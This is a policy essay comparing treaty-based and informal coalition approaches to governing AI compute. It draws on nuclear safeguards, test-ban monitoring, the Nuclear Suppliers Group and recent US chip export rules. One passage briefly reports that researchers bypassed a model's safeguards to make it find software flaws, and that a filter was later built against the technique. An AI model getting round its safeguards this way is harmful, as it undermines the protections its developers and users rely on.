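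In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already on the site, and take dust samples to check for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Adopting one is voluntary, however, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

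If inspectors under a compute treaty checked only declared data centres, they would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. They would also need data on chip sales, electricity connections and imports of cooling equipment. Much of this data would have to come from states that export the hardware, including some that might not be parties to the treaty.

### Keeping secrets

INFCIRC/153 obliges the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. States can reject individual inspectors, and under the Additional Protocol they can cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to part of a site, as long as the agency can still verify what it needs to. They can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. A similar exemption for military data centres would make a compute treaty easier to sign, but states could then carry out the training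 runs their rivals fear most without monitoring.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its reports on Iran to member governments in confidence, but news agencies usually quote them within hours. Raw inspection data are better protected because far fewer people see them. A compute body could likewise give governments its conclusions and let only a small staff see customer records and chip counts.

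Who employs the inspectors also matters. The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons after 1991, relied on experts lent by governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports badly damaged the commission's credibility. The commission's successor hired inspectors as UN employees. A coalition secretariat staffed by officials on loan from Washington or London would face the same suspicion from the start.

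Independent monitoring is fairly cheap by the AI industry's standards. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards and employs a few hundred inspectors. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, at $30,000 a chip, costs $600 million, more than three times that annual spending. Funding still gives members influence, and the United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget.

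### Sensors without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories nevertheless set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories.

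The stations detect seismic waves and sound in the air and oceans, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They add digital signatures to their data so that recipients can detect later changes. Every signatory can get the raw data as well as the commission's analysis. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, more than twenty seismic stations picked up the explosion. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

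The commission supplies the data, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This probably makes the network easier to accept, because a state can take part without giving an international official the power to accuse it.

The network is also limited because states send it data voluntarily. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Some stations later resumed and supplied missing data. On-site inspections, which could settle a doubtful case, can't begin until the treaty is in force.

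Compute telemetry would be easier to withhold than seismic data. Foreign stations can detect a large explosion even if the host country switches off its own, because seismic waves cross borders, but a data centre's customer records stay on site. A network like the one that monitors nuclear tests could work well for satellite images, customs data and voluntary location checks, but it could not force an unwilling owner to reveal what its chips were computing.

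### Intelligence shared among allies

Allies also monitor other countries without any international body. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications under arrangements that go back to the 1940s. A country that receives such material normally needs the originator's permission to pass it on. This rule protects sources, but it often prevents the governments asked to act from examining the evidence themselves.

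In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. The United States did not publish its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008, and the IAEA's director general complained that nobody had told the agency earlier. By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. They still found uranium particles, but the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor.

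Intelligence can also be wrong or forged. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The agency's independence did not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later, but it gave other governments a way to judge the American claim.

The two kinds of evidence can support each other. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The next year, the agency showed its Board American satellite images of two suspected waste sites and asked to inspect the sites. North Korea refused, but the Board did not have to rely on the images alone, because the agency's own measurements also suggested that the declaration was incomplete.

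### When a coalition's own data are enough

A coalition can rely on its own data when only its members need to believe it. If the Netherlands and Japan suspect that a company is diverting chips, they can refuse it a licence without persuading the company or its government. Smuggling cases inside member states don't require a neutral archive either, because national courts can test the evidence. For these purposes, a treaty body would mostly add delay and another place where secrets could leak.

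Monitoring data needs a neutral holder when it will be used to convince a government that distrusts the collector. The clearest case is a limit on both American and Chinese training runs. China would not accept Nvidia's records as proof that a Chinese developer had cheated, and the United States would not accept Huawei's. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale if a coalition wanted India or the UAE to punish a domestic company on American evidence.

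Data centres could keep the raw files and send the neutral body only totals and digital fingerprints of the files, and inspectors could open the files if the totals looked wrong. The body would then hold few commercial or military secrets, and it could use the fingerprints to detect any later change to a file. But a fingerprint can't show whether a file was complete in the first place, so someone would still have to be allowed inside the data centres to count the chips.

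## Whether either form restrains its strongest member

The United States could disregard a compute limit more easily than any of its partners. It hosts most of the AI compute added since 2022, its companies design most of the chips, and its export law covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A partner that accepts a limit needs some assurance that Washington won't unilaterally raise it, sell exemptions or cut off supplies. The main question is whether a treaty would provide more of that assurance than a political agreement.

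### American decisions since January 2025

President Biden's AI Diffusion Framework would have rationed compute across most of the world, and no other country had a vote on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued five days before Biden left office, revised the Commerce Department's chip controls and added a control on the weights (the trained internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. Eighteen partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries had a default cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Poland and Portugal fell under the cap and Germany did not, which split the EU's single market.

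On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but left its contents unclear. When it formally repealed the framework eighteen months later, it dropped the quotas but kept American jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips going anywhere in the world.

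In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. The default had been to refuse such licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review.

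One condition in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. If US customers received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so this would increase Chinese companies' stock of roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents by more than half.

In 2022, Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands to give up sales to China for security reasons. Now that it charges for exceptions to its own controls, both countries have reason to wonder which controls are about security and which are about money. Few H200s have reached China, but this is because Beijing discouraged purchases, not because any partner prevented the sales.

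### Eighteen days without Fable

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory government licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Ten days later, his administration put two models under export controls, which critics called de facto licensing.

The models, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, were Fable 5, meant for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. The government told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down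 for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known American use of export-control powers of its kind.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but it built a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

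In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The settlement was between Washington and an American company, and its published terms contain nothing for allied governments, though their protests may have helped behind the scenes.

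Allies had expected better treatment, but the order treated countries with defence and intelligence pacts with Washington the same as everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet Britain still lost access. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had "switched off" a model that British hospitals were piloting, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", and a European Commission spokesman said that any solution should not discriminate against partners, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

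At Évian, however, European governments mostly asked for better treatment under the American system. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that they lobbied to count as trusted partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, appealed to "mutual interest", since Europeans and Americans use each other's technology. None of this would have limited Washington's power to cut off access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the order ended, the administration was still keeping the most powerful models from allies and judging those allies by how much they helped America win the AI race.

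### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November has two main parts. The first requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the choice of countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

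Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and joined the smaller San Francisco group the same month. Its police had also helped American agents inspect Megaspeed. Despite this cooperation, its companies were not exempted and now need permission that American companies in Singapore do not.

The second part covers remote access. Before November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. An exporter now needs a licence, wherever in the world the chips are going, if four conditions hold:

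- The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They will go into a data centre that supplies computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- The supply to such companies exceeds 12 million points of processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
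- The exporter knows all this at the time of the transaction.

Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Japanese cloud company rents 400 H100s in Tokyo and another 400 in Osaka to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm. At about 15,800 points per chip, each site supplies 6.3 million points, and the two together supply 12.6 million. Under this part of the rule, the company's supplier needs an American licence for the next shipment only if the sites are linked.

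Under the same test, a company that bought chips for its own use and later rents them out above the limit may also need a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt.

About 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform roughly 8 × 10²³ operations in a month, a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for a training run. A tenant could reach that threshold by running them for about a year. The United States has therefore set its own compute limit for data centres in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, at least for Chinese customers.

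It did so without advance public notice or a chance to comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Supporters of coalitions value the contacts between export officials, but these may not help much if another department writes the rules. The US government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its export-control system.

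Washington closed the rental loophole in a day, and a defender of coalitions could point out that any compute regime would have to close it. But Washington relaxed its rule on the H200 just as freely.

### How a president leaves an agreement

These decisions probably broke no promise to partners, because the United States had promised them so little. A binding agreement would have given Japan or Britain grounds for a legal complaint, but the agreement's value would also have depended on how easily a president could withdraw from it.

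| Form | Who approves it | How a president can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Alone in practice, after the required notice | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, left in 2002 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses of Congress | Often alone in practice, though the law is less settled | World Health Organization membership, ended in January 2026 |
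| Sole executive agreement | The president | Alone, after any required notice | Paris climate agreement, left in 2020 and again in 2026 |
| Political commitment | The president | At once, unless the text asks for notice | Iran nuclear deal, left in 2018 |

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1979, members of Congress sued President Carter for ending the defence treaty with Taiwan without their consent. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Later presidents have left several arms control treaties without a Senate vote. In 2019, Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020 without waiting the 120 days.

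A US law of December 2023 bars the president from leaving NATO without the support of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Congress could attach the same condition to a compute treaty. However, no court has tested the NATO law, and some lawyers would argue that the decision to withdraw belongs to the president.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, with no notice period, though inspectors had reported that Iran was staying within the deal's limits. The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November, and most large European companies left Iran to protect their American business. France, Germany and Britain set up a trading channel to avoid the sanctions, but it completed only one transaction.

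Leaving the Iran nuclear deal did limit what the United States could do later. In 2020, it tried to use the deal's snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions, but nearly all the other members of the Security Council refused to recognise its right to do so because it had left.

The Paris Agreement was harder to leave because it barred members from giving notice in its first three years and then required a year's wait. Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, near the end of his term, and his successor rejoined within months. The delay kept the United States in the agreement but did little for its climate policy, because each country chose its own target and the administration stopped pursuing the American one. A compute treaty could copy the waiting period, but it would restrain a president only if the limit, the inspections and the penalties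 all stayed in force throughout it.

North Korea shows how weak a withdrawal clause can be. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to expire. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had only one day left to wait. The other parties have never formally settled whether it has left. The notice period gave American diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, but almost none in 2003. Since the clause restrained a poor and isolated country only while that country found talks useful, a treaty body could hardly expect such a clause to restrain the United States more.

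On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave or stop funding 66 international organisations. They included the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. They also included informal groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments cooperate on internet freedom, so neither legal form protected an institution. The IAEA was not on the list. Later that month the United States left the World Health Organization after a year's notice. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it made full payment of dues a condition of withdrawal, but the government left with dues unpaid.

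New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. It had lasted fifteen years, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic interrupted inspections in 2020. Inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Putin used in 2021. Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired, but Trump preferred to seek a new treaty.

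New START is still the best evidence that a treaty can restrain the United States in an area central to its security. But Russia could have built as many weapons if the Americans had exceeded the limit, and a G7-plus treaty would have no member able to respond in this way. None of the other six G7 countries could match a large American training run. China might be able to, so American restraint would probably be more stable in a treaty with a rival than in one with allies.

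Leaving a treaty is slower and more public than abandoning a political commitment. A notice period of six months or a year gives partners time to change their own export rules and gives Congress time to object, but it doesn't stop a president who is determined to leave.

### What the G7 compliance scores measure

Supporters of informal cooperation can point out that the G7 seems to keep its promises without a treaty. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports average compliance of 78% across all subjects and 92% on AI. Kirton works with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which has scored summit commitments for decades.

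For each commitment it selects, the group usually gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none or almost none. It then turns the average score, s, into a percentage:

compliance = (s + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

With the EU included, there are eight members to score. If all eight comply only partly, the average is 0 and compliance is 50%. If seven comply fully and one partly, the average is 0.875 and compliance is 94%.

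If the United States broke a compute limit and the other seven members kept it, the average score would be (7 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75, and compliance would be 88%. The G7 would score well above its usual average, although the United States hosts 72% of the compute added since 2022. Counting every member equally would be very misleading for compute, though it makes sense for a promise such as teaching digital skills.

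Kirton's 92% average also rests on only the four commitments that the group had scored, at 75%, 100%, 94% and 100%. G7 leaders made 127 AI commitments between 2018 and 2025, including some on quantum computing, and the group had not yet scored any of the 70 from 2025.

Some of those promises were easy to keep. In 2019, the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research results, and they scored 100%. In 2021, they said they would "aim to rally all partners" around a human-centred approach, and they scored 94%. The promise that came closest to needing a budget, a 2018 promise to promote programmes that retrain workers, scored lowest. A government can keep a promise to explore ways to advance its work by holding a meeting, but a compute limit would require it to stop a project that a powerful company wanted to finish.

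Treaties have the same problem. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what those states would have done anyway. Deeper commitments create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. The G7's scores and a treaty's compliance rate are both weak evidence of whether the United States would keep a promise that hurt its interests.

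### What the partners can do

Partners could act without the United States. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) suggests that France could have published extra declarations at Évian for the other six G7 members and guest countries to sign. It also proposes a permanent alliance of market economies without the United States or China. The alliance would be built on the EU and the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore.

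Such an alliance would include the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. But Taiwan and South Korea belong to neither the EU nor the CPTPP, so unless they joined separately, the alliance would lack leading-edge fabrication and most high-bandwidth memory. It could set compute thresholds for its own developers, but without the United States or China it would cover at most 18% of recent AI compute.

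Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Pooling would gradually soften the effects of another American cut-off. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that a proposed EU law aims to triple the bloc's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That is growth of 17% to 25% a year, and many of the new data centres would still need American chips.

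The EU can also regulate access to its market. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, even if they are trained elsewhere, and the Commission can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. American companies want European customers, so this gives the EU leverage over how they test and document their models. Regulating market access would be a weak way to enforce a training limit, though, because a company could train a model above the limit and offer it only outside the EU.

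Before the Évian summit, Macron held a call with Xi Jinping. Matt Pearl, of the US think tank CSIS, sees the call as an attempt to play China off against the United States, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*. A threat to turn to China for compute is weak, because China does not have enough advanced chips for its own developers.

The other members' strongest leverage over the United States is their place in the chip supply chain. South Korean firms make about four-fifths of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia could not replace them quickly. But withholding exports would hurt two of South Korea's largest companies and anger the United States, whose troops help to defend the country. The Netherlands could stop ASML's shipments, but chip plants could keep running their existing machines for some time, and the first plants to suffer would include those in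 Taiwan and South Korea.

A more credible option for partners is to refuse cooperation that Washington still wants. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The bills suggest that these allies do not already do everything Washington asks. The Dutch and Japanese governments could offer matching controls for one year at a time and renew them only if the United States consulted them before changing its own rules. Washington could answer with tariffs or its foreign direct product rule, so the offer would be safer if both governments made it together.

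Allied governments have had more success when an American company wanted the same thing. Industry opposed the diffusion rule too, and Anthropic wanted its foreign customers back. Companies that sell chips and models abroad can help a government seeking access to American technology, but they would oppose that government if it asked the United States to keep a compute limit.

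## Whether a coalition can grow into a treaty body or work beside one

Governments may be able to use both forms. A few states could begin as a coalition and write a treaty once the arrangement works. They could also keep the coalition and set up a treaty body beside it, so that each does the jobs it is better at.

### Starting small

The main theoretical argument for starting small comes from *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. They argue that an organisation can reach deeper cooperation if it starts with the keenest states and admits others as their preferences move closer. Latecomers then have to accept rules they did not write. The EU grew roughly this way, from six states to 27, and candidates must adopt its existing law before they join.

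Suppose six states decide by consensus. Three want a compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and three want 10²⁶. If all six negotiate together, they end up with 10²⁶. If the three that want 10²⁵ start alone, they adopt that limit and can offer the others chips in return for accepting it. Once all six are members, nobody can loosen the limit without the founders' agreement.

But nobody can tighten the limit without the newcomers' agreement either. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a limit fixed at 10²⁵ will be as loose in practice after about two years as 10²⁶ was at the start. The founders would therefore gain about two years from the stricter limit. To keep their advantage, they would need to write automatic reductions into the rules before admitting anyone, or stop deciding by consensus.

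The historical evidence on expanding membership is mixed. Gilligan (2004) notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted some of the world's most protectionist states, including India in 1948, and that former colonies of its members got in almost automatically. Gilligan argues that wide membership need not make an agreement shallow if members can accept different levels of commitment. Different levels work for tariffs, but different compute limits would encourage developers to move to the member with the loosest limit. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* finds that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased their members' trade most when they were smallest, and that the effect faded as more states joined.

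The theory also offers little guidance on turning a political coalition into a treaty, because the EU and the GATT rested on binding agreements from early on. The campaign against landmines is a closer precedent. Canada gathered like-minded governments in Ottawa in October 1996, and 122 states signed a treaty there fourteen months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice of withdrawal. A coalition can therefore produce a treaty quickly, but the absence of the largest powers would matter even more for compute.

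### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the best test of whether an informal group can work beside a treaty. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required safeguards on exports of nuclear material and equipment but did not cover technology itself, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty.

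Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, chose a small, discreet meeting of nuclear suppliers over a large public conference. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and coming under pressure from the other members. American officials thought Japan and West Germany would probably stay out if France did. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, and France agreed to take part.

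Seven states met in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. All but the Soviet Union are G7 countries today. Kissinger's advisers had assumed that the Soviet Union should be included from the start, so the group was never limited to allies.

The promise to France weakened the NSG's first guidelines. Canada wanted importers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities and not only of the items they bought. France objected, so the guidelines left the requirement out. Members stopped meeting in 1978, still divided over the issue, and did not resume until 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The next year they made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply and added a list of dual-use goods. The NSG thus started with shallow rules and deepened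 them only after seventeen years and the discovery in Iraq, which is almost the reverse of the path that Downs and colleagues recommend.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 participating governments. According to its own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), its guidelines have no legal force until members apply them through national law. Each government decides on its own export licences. If one refuses to export a dual-use item, it notifies the others, and they should not approve the same sale without consulting it first.

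Members also change their lists at different speeds. The group publishes agreed changes every year and sends them to the IAEA every three years. Each government may wait for the IAEA to publish the changes before acting, according to Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) slides. The IAEA published changes from 2023 only in April 2026. Waiting that long would be far more harmful for a compute threshold than for most nuclear equipment.

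### What the group added to the treaty

The NPT's parties have never managed to amend it, but because the NSG was informal, it could go beyond the treaty without an amendment. A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards. The NSG, a much smaller group, made this a condition of trade in 1992, and the treaty's parties gave the condition some legitimacy by endorsing it in 1995.

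The NSG has no inspectors, so exporters could ask a buyer to accept safeguards only because a treaty body, the IAEA, already existed to apply them. This is good evidence that a coalition can work beside a treaty body, but not that it can grow into one. The NPT came first, and after fifty years the NSG still has no founding treaty.

States outside the NSG resented its power, as France had predicted. In 2000 the NPT's parties asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear energy. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) objects more generally to "unilaterally imposed prescriptions". The NSG replies that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned countries with unsafeguarded programmes. Even if that is true, those countries had no vote on the conditions.

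### The exemption for India

In 2008 the NSG waived its central rule for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons programme outside safeguards. The United States wanted to sell India civilian nuclear technology, partly to build a closer partnership, and needed the NSG's consent.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland warned in August that the deal would undermine the NPT, according to WILPF, an international women's peace organisation. Members proposed about fifty amendments. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) reports that opposition faded under American pressure and that the final text had only a dozen superficial changes. Austria and Ireland held out longest. President Bush reportedly spoke to China's president before the last day of talks, according to Pacific Forum (2019). The Chinese delegation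 stayed away that day, and the German chair announced a consensus after three hours.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows sales only for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA safeguards. India also promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Defenders could say the exemption gave inspectors access to more Indian reactors than they would otherwise have had. But India got the access to nuclear trade that NPT members had given up nuclear weapons to obtain. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the objectors could have stopped the exemption, but none was willing to keep refusing the group's strongest member.

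The consensus rule has worked better at keeping India out of the group itself. India applied for membership in 2016, and Pakistan followed. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, notes that support from most members, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, is not enough. ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* coverage attributes the deadlock to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) sees a benefit in the consensus rule because it may deter attempts to weaken the guidelines. The Indian case suggests that a determined great power can get around that protection when the objectors are smaller members.

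### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield applies the nuclear model to AI most fully, with four institutions that could grow in stages:

- **National regulation.** Developers would notify their government before large training runs, and later submit risk assessments, accept data-centre audits and seek approval before release.
- **An International AI Agency.** This counterpart to the IAEA would write standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI.
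- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.
- **An allied AI project.** The United States, its allies and companies would pool their largest training runs, starting with a pilot.

Each stage would build on something governments already do. The agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and the chip agreement would grow out of export controls. A registry and random audits would come before any new hardware was added to the chips. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and were expanded later.

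The agency's duty to spread benefits gives countries without large AI companies a reason to accept inspections. It also creates a conflict between promoting a technology and policing it, which the IAEA has long faced.

The allied project makes it harder to persuade China to accept the plan. The countries running the world's most powerful AI project would also control the chip supply and have great influence over the agency that certified everyone else. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. By then, those adversaries might see the certificates as a way to protect the project's lead.

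### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met an agreed standard, and leave the regulators to supervise companies. Members would refuse imports of goods that incorporated AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Belfield notes that this differs from the IAEA model, in which international inspectors examine particular facilities.

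Similarly, in aviation, a treaty body called the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the US aviation regulator assesses whether other governments enforce them. If a government doesn't, the regulator restricts its airlines' access to the US market. After the regulator downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the rating recovered in September 2023.

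Certification would let a small secretariat cover many companies and would keep most trade secrets in their home countries. But it would depend on national regulators telling the truth about their own largest firms. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car, whereas chips are much easier to withhold. The plan leaves out military AI, which makes it more acceptable to governments but less useful against the training runs they may fear most.

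Certifiers would immediately face a problem with the United States, which has no federal law that licenses large training runs. A strict standard might exclude it, even though it designs most of the chips.

### The Financial Stability Board

Semafor notes that Mark Carney, who likened OpenAI's proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The board's history fits the idea of a growing coalition better than the NSG's does. In 1999 the G7 created a Financial Stability Forum and soon added a few other financial centres. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 renamed it, gave it a charter and brought in China, India and other large economies. It now covers 24 countries and territories and the EU.

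The charter commits members to apply international financial standards and undergo regular peer reviews, but states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. In a peer review, experts from other members' authorities examine how a country applies a standard, discuss their findings with its officials and publish recommendations. The board works by consensus and cannot fine anyone. It influences members mainly by having their finance ministries and central banks help write the standards and then explain to their peers why they have not adopted any that they leave out.

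Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board has published a yearly list of the world's most important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. A similar list of the largest AI developers could trigger audits in every member state. But the board's influence is limited. When Credit Suisse, one of the listed banks, was failing in March 2023, Swiss authorities arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS instead of using the type of wind-down plan the board had promoted for years. In a later peer review, the board could only recommend improvements.

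Financial regulators also keep shared data at the Bank for International Settlements, which was founded under a 1930 convention and is protected by legal immunities. Its hub collects data on the largest banks from national supervisors and sends reports back to them. A compute coalition could likewise store its shared data with an existing treaty organisation, without first negotiating one of its own.

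The designs divide the three powers as follows.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who imposes the cost | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG and IAEA | Suppliers set export conditions; treaties set safeguards duties | Exporting states | The IAEA holds safeguards data; suppliers hold sales data |
| Belfield | International agency, building on national rules | Chip-exporting states | National regulators, with agency monitoring |
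| Trager and colleagues | International organisation | Member states, through trade | Mostly national regulators |
| Financial Stability Board model | Members, by consensus | National regulators | National regulators, with a shared hub |

### Licences tied to inspections

The most natural way to divide the work on compute would be to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A treaty body would set the threshold, inspect data centres and keep the records. The states that control the chip supply would stay in a coalition and license exports only to buyers with a valid certificate from the inspectors.

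Suppose a company in India wants 4,000 advanced chips a month. India accepts inspections, and the treaty body issues a one-year certificate. The United States and Taiwan check the certificate before approving each shipment. If inspectors find an undeclared training run, they withdraw the certificate, and the exporting countries stop deliveries under existing laws. The treaty body needs no customs officers, and the exporters do not have to ask India to trust American intelligence.

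A slow finding would let a buyer under investigation keep receiving chips. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer the case to the Security Council until September 2026, fifteen months later. At 4,000 chips a month, a buyer whose certificate stayed valid would receive 60,000 in that time. If they were H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under two months. Inspectors should therefore be able to suspend a certificate while they investigate, instead of waiting for a formal finding.

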